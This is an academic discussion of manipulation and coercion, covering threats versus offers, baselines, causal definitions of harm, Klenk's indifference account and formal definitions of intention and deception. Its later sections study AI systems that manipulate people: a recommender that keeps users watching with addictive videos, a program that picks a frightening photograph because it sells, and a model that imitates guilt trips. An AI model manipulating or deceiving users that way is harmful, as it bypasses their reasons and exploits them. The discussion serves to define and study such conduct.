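In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed a restriction that might exclude the employer. Pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. An employer who states the terms of a job need not be looking for a weakness, but Irving is targeting one if he threatens to sulk because he knows that Tonya can't bear people being angry with her. A model can include how strongly she reacts to sulking, but someone has to decide when a strong reaction is a weakness, since some strong reactions, such as those that come from caring a great deal about a friend, don't seem to be.

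### Changing beliefs and changing options

Rudinow's case of Smith on the water tower combines influence through beliefs with influence through options:

Smith's stunt → what the police believe → their request to the clinic → the admitting officer's options → Smith's admission.

If we intervened on the police officers' belief so that they realised Smith was pretending, they would presumably not ask the clinic to keep him, and the admitting officer could turn him away again. Telling the admitting officer the truth would change nothing, because Smith influences her through her options rather than her beliefs.

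A path criterion that classifies influence through beliefs as manipulative and influence through options as legitimate would miss emotional blackmail, which works by changing the target's options. Classifying influence through options as manipulative would cover emotional blackmail, but it would also cover every job offer, since job offers change options too.

Influence through options is also difficult for theories based on mistakes. *Manipulation* (Harrison, 2015), a review of a collection of essays, describes what Barnhill calls "manipulation via an ideal response", in which the manipulator changes the target's circumstances so that the ideal response to them is the one he wants. Barnhill sets this category aside, and Harrison doubts that Barnhill's theory could cover it, since the target doesn't fall short of any ideal.

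### Threats and offers

Suppose the ferry trip is worth 5 to Tonya and Irving's friendship is worth 8. In one version, they are already friends, and he says he will end the friendship if she goes. In the other, they are not yet friends, and he says he will become her friend if she stays.

| | Threat to end a friendship | Offer of a new friendship |
|---|---|---|
| She goes, and Irving has proposed nothing | 5 + 8 = 13 | 5 |
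| She stays, and Irving has proposed nothing | 8 | 0 |
| She goes after his proposal | 5 | 5 |
| She stays after his proposal | 8 | 8 |

After his proposal, she chooses between options worth 5 and 8 in both versions, and she stays at home. The causal route is also the same. His proposal changes what each option is worth to her, and she picks the better one. If a path criterion classifies this route as manipulative, that classification applies to both the offer and the threat.

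The amount of pressure doesn't distinguish the threat from the offer either. In both versions, going would have been better by 5 without the proposal, and staying is better by 3 with it, so Irving has shifted the balance by 8 each time. The versions differ only in where Tonya started, so the threat lowers the value of her best option from 13 to 8, while the offer raises it from 5 to 8.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, any proposal of the form "I will do C if and only if you do A" can be a threat or an offer. For example, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell which it is, we compare the consequence the target likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. The proposal is a threat if that consequence is worse than the baseline. Tonya would rather have Irving's friendship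 than be without it. Being without it is worse than her baseline in the first version, but not in the second.

A structural causal model can make this comparison if it includes a variable for whether she and Irving are already friends. We remove his proposal and calculate what she would have had without it. If that were always the right baseline, the model could distinguish threats from offers without any moral judgment.

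Feinberg tries to avoid baselines in his account of coercion. He asks how unwelcome the target finds the threatened consequence and how much pressure she feels. These are psychological facts, so a structural model could include them. But on his account a tempting enough offer is coercive, and so is a threat to pat someone on the back who is terrified of it.

### What would have happened and what should have happened

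In a 1969 article that shaped most later work on coercion, Robert Nozick described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave does A. Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave and doing A is worth −4. Without the proposal, the slave would have had −10. Now he can choose between −10 and −4, so compared with what would have happened, the owner has made him an offer. Yet it seems obvious that the slave does A under threat of a beating. To count the proposal as a threat, we have to compare it with what the owner owes the slave, which is at least not to beat him.

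The two baselines also differ in another of Nozick's cases, where a drug dealer says he will stop supplying a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. They may also differ when a passer-by finds a woman drowning and demands an exorbitant payment for an easy, risk-free rescue.

| Proposal | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what the proposer owes |
|---|---|---|
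| The owner will spare the slave if he does A | offer | threat |
| The dealer will keep selling drugs if the customer assaults someone | threat | offer, if the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all |
| The passer-by will save the woman if she pays | offer | threat, if she has a right to an easy rescue |

To settle the drowning case with the moral baseline, we need to know what the passer-by owes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that it is unclear whether refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights.

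When the baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one that the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, and the dealer's customer would prefer to keep getting drugs, so both proposals are threats. Michael Gorr argues that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and customers would like free electricity. If their preferences alone counted, it would be coercive to fire people who don't work or cut off people who don't pay.

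David Zimmerman's proposal is more promising for causal models. He imagines a destitute person on an island whose only prospective employer offers very low pay. If the employer also stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman thinks we should compare the job with what the islander could have had without this interference. In a structural model, we can remove the interference and compute what the islander would have had. His proposal also gives plausible results for the slave and the drowning woman. Without interference, the owner would not be beating the slave, but the woman would still be drowning, because the passer-by did not put her in the water.

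However, the modeller must decide which of the proposer's actions count as interference. If we remove only Irving's proposal, Tonya keeps his friendship, so the proposal is a threat. If we remove everything he does for her, she loses the friendship, and his proposal looks like an offer to restore it. We can compute both counterfactuals, but the equations don't determine which one is the baseline.

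### Should the baseline be moral?

Alan Wertheimer defended a moral baseline in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than she ought to be. How well off she ought to be often depends on her rights. A threat is coercive only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in, which he considers a moral judgment too. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she would still have a reasonable choice to refuse to commit murder.

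Tonya probably has no right to Irving's friendship, so if Wertheimer's baseline includes only her rights, Irving doesn't threaten her when he says he will end the friendship. That may be the right verdict about coercion, but it leaves emotional blackmail unexplained. A theory of manipulation could use a broader baseline, such as what decent friends owe each other, which would include not making a friendship depend on one ferry trip.

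Another possibility comes from ordinary blackmail, such as threatening to report a person's crimes to the police unless they join a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but according to Kiener, some theorists think the proposal is illegitimate because it ties the report to an unrelated demand. Similarly, Irving is free to end the friendship and free to ask Tonya to stay, but perhaps he shouldn't make the friendship depend on her staying. If Tonya were abandoning her sick mother, though, it might be proper for him to say that he couldn't stay friends with someone who did that. To apply this idea, we would have to decide which demands are properly connected to which consequences.

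Wood thinks moral argument goes better when words like "coercion" and "manipulation" refer to objective facts that can give us reasons to condemn something. If "manipulation" simply meant wrongful influence, calling an act manipulative could not help explain why it was wrong. Defenders of non-moral definitions of coercion also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce someone just as a robber does.

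The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that Wood is criticising accounts that make manipulation wrong by definition. A baseline of what friends owe each other doesn't do this. It brings a moral judgment about Irving's duties as a friend into the definition, but it leaves open whether he was right to neglect them, as he might be if the ferry were about to sink and Tonya wouldn't believe him. It therefore avoids the most obvious charge of circularity.

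On Wood's own account, as Harrison explains it, manipulation makes some options less attractive without removing them, while coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. Irving's threat lowers the value of going, from 13 to 5, and his offer leaves it at 5, so the account separates the two. The slave owner's proposal doesn't make refusal less attractive, since refusing means the usual beating. Wood can still say that the slave is coerced, because a beating isn't an acceptable alternative, but this requires a standard for what is acceptable. Serena Olsaretti proposes an objective list of human needs, which she regards as morally neutral. Even if she is right, the list has to be added to the causal model.

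### Causal definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm with causal models have run into the same problem. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a utility for each outcome and a default utility, d, to a structural causal model. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below d;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

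An event can meet the second condition even if the person would have been no better off without it. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use lets us hold some variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not actually kill him, so we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, and he lives. If the default is that he stays alive, the heart attack harmed him.

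Beckers and colleagues need the default, d, to tell harming people from merely failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases can have the same graph, equations and utilities, and differ only in d. They think Batman harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but doesn't harm Robin, who has no claim to the clubs. They offer no general recipe for choosing d, because many factors can matter and reasonable people may disagree.

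Irving's threat leaves Tonya with 8 instead of 13. Under this definition, he has harmed her if her entitlement to take the ferry and keep her friend sets d at 13, but not if d is 8 or less. This is not a definition of manipulation, which doesn't always harm its target, as the flirting nurse showed. But the example shows that causal theories of harm and of pressure both have to specify a baseline.

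The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that avoids a worse crash with a stationary car by swerving into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. They conclude that if the autonomous car's only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The slave owner could also argue that the alternative was worse, since without his proposal he would have beaten the slave as usual. That defence fails once the model includes the option of leaving the slave alone.

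A rival definition of harm, in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), compares what someone did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction, even though following the guidelines is the natural default. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts too much as harm, since an action can cause someone's utility to fall below the default without harming them. The two groups disagree about what kind of default to use, but both definitions need one.

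Path-specific effects also need a reference value, as the choice between cat and panda posts showed. Richens and colleagues use these effects in a more general version of their definition. Beckers and colleagues complain that modellers can then tailor their results by choosing the paths, and call for a more principled way to choose them.

### Can we enter the baseline as a parameter?

A defender of causal models might reply that we can add the baseline as a parameter. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. They describe a hospital whose AI system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the missed diagnosis with the one a human would probably have made. The hospital says the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible while using it. The two sides can agree about every causal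 fact and still disagree about which default to use as the baseline, and the model makes that disagreement explicit.

The reply is partly convincing. Once we specify what Irving owes Tonya, we can use the model to check whether his proposal leaves her with less than that and whether it changed her choice. If she would have stayed at home anyway, he may have tried to pressure her, but it didn't work. The model also helps when someone complies for an unrelated reason. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. If we remove the gun and leave her pity unchanged, she still hands over the money, which fits most theorists' view that the robber did not coerce her.

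But no experiment on Tonya could measure what Irving owes her or how guilty she ought to feel. Custom is an unreliable substitute. It works fairly well for tips, because it affects what a waiter can reasonably expect, but it fails for the slave, whose owner customarily beats him.

A modeller could adopt a rule, such as "friends shouldn't make their friendship depend on small favours", and use it to set the baseline in many cases instead of setting each one by hand. The supplemented model would then be more than a list of verdicts, because other people could criticise the rule before they knew what it implied about Irving.

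### Can one theory cover trickery and pressure?

Even with a baseline in place, threatening Tonya seems to have little in common with misleading her about the sea. Rudinow covers both by defining manipulation as influence that works either through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and several later philosophers have followed him. Disjunctive definitions like this cover more tactics than a theory of trickery or pressure alone. A modeller can apply them by counting an influence as manipulative if it meets either condition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation objects that an "or" doesn't explain why we use one concept for both. The entry allows that there may be two different kinds of manipulation, but recommends looking for a common feature before accepting this.

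Patricia Greenspan suggests that cases of manipulation "have a foot in both" coercion and deception. Many do. A teenager who presses a friend to smoke may also exaggerate how much everyone else will despise the friend for refusing. But if everyone really would despise the friend, the teenager could tell the truth and still be using peer pressure. Iago can likewise mislead Othello without putting any pressure on him. If manipulation always required both pressure and deception, neither of these cases would count.

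On Noggle's Mistake Account (*Manipulation*, 2025), trickery and manipulative pressure both work by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Trickery gives people faulty states, such as false beliefs or excessive guilt. Manipulative pressure works when, and because, the target shows weakness of will (akrasia), which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do.

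Suppose Irving threatens only to sulk for an evening if Tonya goes on the trip. The sulking would reduce the trip's value to her from 5 to 4, which is still better than the 0 she would get from staying at home. She can see that she should go, but she can't face the sulking, so she stays. Irving's threat has changed the option she chooses (Y) without changing the option she judges best (J).

The influence here reaches her choice without passing through her judgment, but a path criterion based on that fact can't distinguish this case from one where pressure cures weakness of will. Suppose Tonya thinks she should see a doctor but keeps putting it off, and Irving nags her until she goes. He has again changed Y without changing J, but this time he has brought her choice into line with her judgment. To separate the two cases, we can use a structural causal model to check whether J and Y match before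 and after the influence.

The Mistake Account therefore has a considerable advantage for expressing manipulation in a causal model, because it doesn't require us to know what Irving owes Tonya. We can identify manipulative pressure using only her own judgment and the general norm that people should do what they judge best. That norm still comes from outside the equations, but like the norm that beliefs should be true, it is the same in every case.

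The threat to end the friendship is harder for Noggle to explain. Once Irving has made it, staying is worth 8 to Tonya and going is worth 5. She judges that she should stay, and she does, so J and Y match. If there is no other mistake in her thinking, the Mistake Account implies that Irving has not manipulated her, although people call this kind of tactic emotional blackmail. Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and Noggle's own encyclopedia entry leaves open whether that idea is convincing.

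Noggle could accept this result and say that Irving has only driven a hard bargain. Or he could say that Tonya does make a mistake, because the friendship of someone who would threaten her like this isn't worth 8. He would then need a standard for how much she ought to value the friendship, and her choices show only how much she does value it.

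## Does manipulation depend on the influencer's intentions or carelessness?

Noggle tries to give a single account of trickery and pressure, based on a mistake that the target makes in both. Other philosophers look for the common feature in the influencer. Iago misleads Othello and Irving threatens to end a friendship, but both men may have the same attitude toward the people they influence.

Claudia Mills describes one such attitude in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A bad reason is enough if it moves the target, and it may work better than a good one.

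In 2003 Marcia Baron proposed that manipulativeness is a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. People at one extreme influence others too little, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. Manipulative people influence others too much, or in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The encyclopedia entry questions whether this is enough to identify manipulation, since coercion is also an excess of influence. A person can also influence someone too much by giving them sound arguments when they have every right to decide alone and have made clear that the arguments are unwelcome, but that doesn't seem manipulative.

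### Joan's gifts

According to Noggle's 1996 theory, manipulators try to lead their targets astray. Kate Manne's example of Joan suggests that manipulation does not require this intention. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, show her too little attention. The gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

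Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. But young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, and so do some adults who manipulate out of habit. The encyclopedia entry calls it counterintuitive to say that such people can't act manipulatively.

The conference draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* holds that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, but that the intention need not be conscious, because people can act intentionally without deliberating or understanding their own motives.

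A structural causal model can represent an unconscious aim by using one variable for whether Joan expects, at some level, that her gifts will cause guilt, and another for whether she is aware of expecting it. If we set the expectation to "no guilt" and she starts sending ordinary presents, then the prospect of guilt was helping to produce the lavish ones, even if she would deny it. Some formal definitions of intention rely on tests like this. The test would be hard to run in practice, because relatives who felt no guilt might also seem cold, and Joan might stop giving for that reason.

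Baron thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation, even if the manipulator doesn't aim to cause guilt or error. He intends, perhaps without realising it, to get the other person to do what he wants, and he is reckless about how he does so. Joan fits this description if she wants attention and takes no care over how her gifts will get it.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also gives an example that counts against requiring an aim to mislead. A cafeteria manager who puts salad in a prominent place usually wants students to eat more salad. Another manager might do the same because he wants them to choose food for bad reasons. The second aim is stranger, but the two managers seem equally manipulative, or equally innocent.

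### Careless about what?

Gorin and Klenk both describe what a manipulator fails to care about. Gorin's 2018 definition covers only influence that "deliberately" fails to track reasons, so it may exclude Joan. Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* includes her more easily, because it requires only that influencers not care whether their *method* reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. It can do this through feelings as well as arguments.

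In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this attitude indifference. He had earlier called it carelessness, but that word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan their influence with great care. He compares them to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true.

This account covers some cases that Noggle's theory misses. Suppose a politician makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will respond angrily and put off undecided voters. Their anger is fitting, so he hasn't moved it away from any ideal. But he provoked it because it was useful to him, and would have done so whether or not it was fitting.

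It also matters whether the influencer is indifferent to the method or to the result. The caring surgeon who switches between survival and death rates wants a reasonable result, but she picks her wording because it works. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new drug without caring about the goals of everyone who passes it. If only indifference to the result counted, the marketer would be a manipulator and the surgeon would not. On Klenk's view, indifference to the method counts instead, so the surgeon is a manipulator and the marketer is not.

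### The alarm seller

Klenk's account implies the causal claim that a manipulator's choice of method depends on how well the method works and not on whether it reveals reasons. He suggests that causal models could help identify manipulation, but leaves building one to future work. A small example shows what such a model must include.

Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms by post can send householders one of two messages. The first gives accurate figures showing that break-ins have risen in their town, and it persuades 40% of them to buy. The second is a staged photograph of a masked man beside a sleeping child, which contains no information about their risk but persuades 60%. For each message, let p be the share of householders it persuades, and let r be 1 if it reveals a reason to buy and 0 if it doesn't.

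A careless seller picks the message with the highest p, while a careful seller picks the message with the highest p among those with r = 1.

| | Figures persuade 40%, photograph 60% | Figures persuade 70%, photograph 60% | Figures persuade 70% but come from the wrong town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless seller | photograph | figures | figures |
| Careful seller | figures | figures | neither |

In the middle column, both sellers send the same message. Their messages differ in the last column, where the figures describe another town with the same name. This makes r 0, but householders don't notice, so p is still 0.7. The careful seller drops the figures, while the careless one still sends them.

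Klenk states his own test as two conditionals, and an influencer manipulates if either of them is false:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. The method that the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the target.

The careless seller fails the second conditional when he sends the photograph. He passes it when he sends accurate figures, so the verdict then depends on the first conditional, which doesn't mention how persuasive the method would have been. Suppose householders check where the figures come from, and figures from the wrong town would persuade only 10%. He would send the photograph instead of those figures, so when he sends accurate figures he passes both conditionals, even though he cares only about sales.

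Klenk's own example has the same problem. A politician discovers that voters want to protect the environment, and she wins their votes with good arguments for protecting it, though she doesn't care about it herself. *Interpersonal Manipulation* counts this as manipulation. But if voters would see through bad arguments, she would not use them, so her choice also depends on whether her arguments reveal reasons.

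In a causal graph of this case, p affects both sellers' choices, and r affects p if householders check the figures. Only the careful seller's choice also has a direct arrow from r. We can detect that arrow by changing r while holding p fixed, as in the last column. If C(p, r) is a seller's response to figures with those values, we compare C(0.7, 1) with C(0.7, 0). The careless seller sends the figures in both cases.

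This is a path-specific effect, but the path lies in the influencer's decision, not in the target's mind. The same-route argument therefore does not apply, because it concerned only what happens from the message onward. An influencer can still be manipulative when the direct arrow is present. A hoaxer who enjoyed fooling people might insist on messages that reveal nothing, and his choice would also depend directly on r, so the model's functions have to show that revealing reasons counts in a message's favour.

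Other incentives can also hide indifference. If a regulator fines sellers for misleading figures, the careless seller will reject such figures even when p stays at 0.7. Like the liar who expects to be checked, he has an outside motive for behaving well, so we have to hold the fine fixed too. *Interpersonal Manipulation* allows that manipulators may care about reasons as a means to something else, but not for their own sake. We therefore have to remove every other benefit of being informative and check whether the influencer still cares about it.

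Sometimes the available methods don't let us run the test. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case in which Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, can be influenced only by written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks one could still manipulate Spock, so he adds the second conditional. But a sound proof satisfies that conditional too. To find out whether the sender cares about reasons, we would have to ask what the sender would do if Spock also accepted bad proofs.

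### When the evidence happens to win

When the figures persuade 70%, the careless seller sends householders accurate, relevant information, but Klenk would still say that the seller acts manipulatively. Klenk imagines a political trickster who switches to good arguments because he learns that voters are rational and well informed. Klenk thinks there is "a lingering sense" that the trickster is still a manipulator, because the trickster cares only about what works.

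A natural objection is that nothing has gone wrong for the householders. They learned something true about their risk and acted on it, as they would have if the careful seller had written to them. Companies presumably choose a lot of accurate advertising because it sells. If that makes the advertising manipulative, the marketer with the informative poster may be a manipulator after all, since he could have chosen the poster only for its effect on sales.

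Klenk can accept that manipulation is this common because he doesn't think it is always wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that lovers sometimes manipulate each other legitimately, and that parents often manipulate young children without taking care to explain their reasons. But he also recognises the danger of defining manipulation too broadly, and mentions generative AI systems in particular.

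The distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated offers a better reply. If the seller's indifference is an injustice of the kind that *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* uses to explain manipulated behaviour, we can measure how much it explains by replacing his rule with the careful seller's:

- When the figures persuade 40%, the careless seller's photograph persuades 60%. The careful seller would have sent the figures, so indifference accounts for 20 percentage points of sales.
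- When the figures persuade 70%, both sellers send them, so indifference accounts for none.

On this view, the seller has the same manipulative policy in both situations, but he manipulates householders only in the first. This fits the judgments that he is no better a person when the evidence happens to work, and that his customers then have little to complain about.

Klenk might resist this conclusion. The same chapter discusses a version of the story in which Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain that Iago had led him to it in a bad way. That complaint seems fair because Iago's planted clues, unlike the householders' figures, were not good evidence.

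### Threats that give people reasons

The indifference view is supposed to explain both trickery and pressure. In one of its test cases, Mark tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." This is emotional blackmail, and *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it a paradigm of manipulation.

But Mark's threat gives Carola a reason to eat, and she recognises it. If it had given her no reason, it would not have worked, and he would presumably have tried something else, so he seems to satisfy both of Klenk's conditionals. If we hold effectiveness fixed, it is easier to call Mark indifferent, since he might use any words that got her to eat. But the same would be true of many robbers, and Klenk wants to distinguish manipulation from coercion because he thinks coercion depends on giving people good reasons to comply.

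Klenk could require a method to reveal reasons the target already had, instead of creating new ones. The alarm seller's figures would pass this test and Mark's threat would fail. But an honest job offer also creates a reason to do the work, so the account would need a baseline to separate offers from threats, and the indifference view seemed to avoid needing one.

### What counts as revealing a reason?

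Like the earlier variable for what a target has most reason to do, r needs a standard from outside the causal model.

Klenk finds one example hard to classify. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk has us assume there are good reasons to do so. Because of whom Bart trusts, he can only take in information that favours Donald Trump. But Bart loves donkeys and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should hold office, so Kelly points out that Biden's party is associated with donkeys. Kelly has shown Bart a reason if r depends on what Bart believes, but if r depends on the reasons Bart really has, the donkeys are irrelevant and Kelly has used whatever works.

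A more realistic dispute concerns laws in some American states that require women to view an ultrasound image before an abortion. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* argues that the requirement is manipulative, even though the image deceives nobody, because it is meant to change a decision women have already made and not to help them decide. A supporter could reply that the image reveals a morally important fact. Under the choice-of-method test, we would ask whether legislators would still require the image if they thought it revealed nothing relevant but changed just as many decisions. The answer can help resolve the dispute about their motives, but it can't settle whether the image reveals a reason.

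### Can a program manipulate without a mind?

Suppose the alarm company replaces the careless seller with a program. The program tries both messages on a few hundred householders and sends everyone else the one that sold more alarms. Its rule is to pick the highest p, so its choice has the same structural model as the careless seller's. Anyone who says that the seller manipulates people but the program doesn't has to point to a difference outside the model, such as the seller's understanding of what he is doing.

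Many online systems similarly try different posts, notifications and layouts, and keep the ones that increase purchases or time on the site. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) focuses on manipulation that no human explicitly intended, because systems increasingly show abilities that their designers did not foresee. Philosophers have taken several positions on whether unintended influence of this kind is manipulation.

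Some say that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind in the influencer. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* supports a version of this position in which whether the target's behaviour is manipulated depends on whether an injustice explains it. On this view, if Iago turned out to be an android, the same thing would be wrong with Othello's beliefs. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his conduct would be tragic but not manipulated. Any theory that leaves out the influencer's mind has to explain how a program differs from a dream, and this one does so by appeal to injustice.

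Others hold that manipulation requires intent, so a program without a mind can't manipulate anyone. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers the possibility that people who say algorithms manipulate us are speaking loosely about the designers and companies behind the algorithms.

A middle position is that only beings with intentions can fully manipulate, but machines can do something similar. According to the encyclopedia entry, Pepp and her co-authors suggest that technologies may manipulate in a looser sense. Nyholm argues that technologies can relate to people in "manipulation-like ways", and that a team of humans and technology can manipulate people.

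Klenk thinks that indifference is enough for manipulation. The influence must have a purpose, but he understands purpose as function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, even if no individual designer intended to trap them. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos to keep people watching, and its selection doesn't depend on whether an extremist video gives a user any reason to watch it.

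The encyclopedia entry also mentions the view that a program is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

These positions give different verdicts when the alarm company's program sends the frightening photograph:

| Position | The designer wanted to exploit people's fear | The designer never thought about it | The designer took reasonable care to prevent it |
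|---|---|---|---|
| No intent is needed | manipulation | manipulation | manipulation |
| Intent is needed | manipulation by the designer | not manipulation | not manipulation |
| Programs manipulate in a looser sense | manipulation by the designer and program together | something like manipulation | something like manipulation |
| Indifference is enough | manipulation | manipulation | manipulation, unless the precautions make the program's choice depend on r |
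| The designer's lack of care is enough | manipulation | manipulation | not manipulation |

The middle column matters most in practice, because a designer who asks only for more sales may never learn which messages the program sends. If manipulation required intent, nobody would be manipulating the householders in this case, even though they receive the same photograph for the same reason as the careless seller's customers.

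The indifference view avoids that result, but its verdict can depend on what we count as the influencer. Suppose a health service writes ten accurate explanations of a vaccine and uses a program to find the one that persuades the most people. The program by itself is indifferent, because it would promote a misleading explanation just as readily if someone added one. But the staff would never add one. If we treat the staff and the program as a single influencer, r affects the choice because it determines which messages the program can consider. The combined system therefore passes the test, which seems right.

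Some systems don't select messages by their effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data. Such a system might produce a guilt trip because people write guilt trips, even though nothing in its training favoured messages that work. Its choice wouldn't depend on r, so it would be as indifferent to reasons as the alarm company's program. But Klenk also requires the influence to have the function of affecting someone, and it is less clear that an imitated guilt trip has that function. If it doesn't, his view implies that the system hasn't manipulated the reader, even if the reader feels guilty and gives in.

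## Can formal definitions of intention and deception be extended to manipulation?

Klenk allows that a program without a mind can manipulate people, because he looks at its function rather than its intentions. Some computer scientists instead define intention so that a program can have one. On their definitions, what an agent intends depends on which outcomes give it a reason to act as it does, which can be computed from a structural causal model. They have also used intention to define deception. Since deceiving people is a common way to manipulate them, the same approach might yield a definition of manipulation.

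### Games on a causal graph

In the ferry model, Tonya follows a fixed rule of staying at home whenever she believes the ferry is dangerous. A structural causal game is a structural causal model in which several agents each have decision and utility variables. In a game, Tonya's choice is a decision like Irving's, and she has her own utility, say 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for acting on what the agent observes. Once every agent has a policy, the outside factors determine everything else. A setting is one complete set of values for these factors.

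They often assume that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. This makes it harder for Irving to lie, because he can fool Tonya only while she is wrong about his policy. Other deceptions can succeed even in equilibrium, as in the army game that Sahbane and colleagues used to test path-specific objectives.

### What an agent intends

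In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention in three steps, beginning with actions. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and expected the action to turn out at least as well as any other.

The next step concerns what the agent wants to affect. Let a be the action, a′ an alternative from a chosen reference set, and O(a) the values that some outcome variables O take under a. The agent intends to affect O if, for some a′,

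E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O(a))],

and no smaller set of variables would do. In words, if O were going to turn out as it does under a anyway, some alternative would be at least as good, so the agent would have no further reason to choose a. The agent also intends to affect each variable in such a set.

On a safe night, lying earns Irving 1 and silence earns him 0. If Tonya were going to stay at home anyway, silence would also earn him 1, so he intends to affect her choice. He also intends to affect her belief, because silence would earn him 1 if she already thought the ferry was dangerous. Now suppose a neighbour overhears the lie and cancels her own trip. Silence would still earn Irving 0 if the neighbour were going to cancel anyway, so her cancellation is only a side effect.

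The reference set can change the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 (worth 5 units of utility to him) and impresses his girlfriend (worth 3). Another job would pay the same and please his parents (worth 2). Working at either job reduces his utility by 1.

| | Compared with no job | Compared with the other job |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job he takes | 7 | 7 |
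| Value of the alternative | 0 | 6 |
| Alternative, if he got the money anyway | 5 | 6 |
| Alternative, if he impressed her anyway | 3 | 9 |
| Alternative, if he got both anyway | 8 | 9 |

He intends both to earn money and to impress her if his choice is compared with having no job, but only to impress her if it is compared with taking the other job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with the default, or with what society regards as the moral choice, but they accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

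The last step identifies the outcome the agent intends, which is the best one the agent thinks the action could produce. A doctor who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a problem with this last step. They describe a recommender that tries to keep a user watching. Its best outcome would be for the user to fall asleep with the app running, but it can't make this happen. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it tries to bring about.

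Ward and colleagues therefore compare whole policies and ask in which settings an outcome gives the agent a reason to choose its policy. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if guaranteeing that outcome there, as part of a minimal set of such guarantees, would make some other policy just as good. If the user would fall asleep whatever the recommender did, the recommender didn't intend that.

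They also prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, so a graph can show only that an intention is possible.

Intention alone doesn't identify manipulation. In the recommender example, a user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches any video that matches that preference or is addictive. The recommender gets a reward of 1 if the user watches, which it can guarantee either by showing what the user prefers or by showing addictive videos. Always showing comedy would average only 0.5. Compared with that policy, the other two are both ways of getting drama lovers to watch, so under the definition the recommender has the same intention in both cases. Yet Ward and colleagues call only the addictive policy manipulative.

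### The army that looks strong

Deception adds a false belief to intention. Sahbane and colleagues take their definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt. An influencer deceives a target about a proposition if:

1. the influencer intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target has a false belief about the proposition;
3. the influencer does not believe the proposition.

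They define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false.

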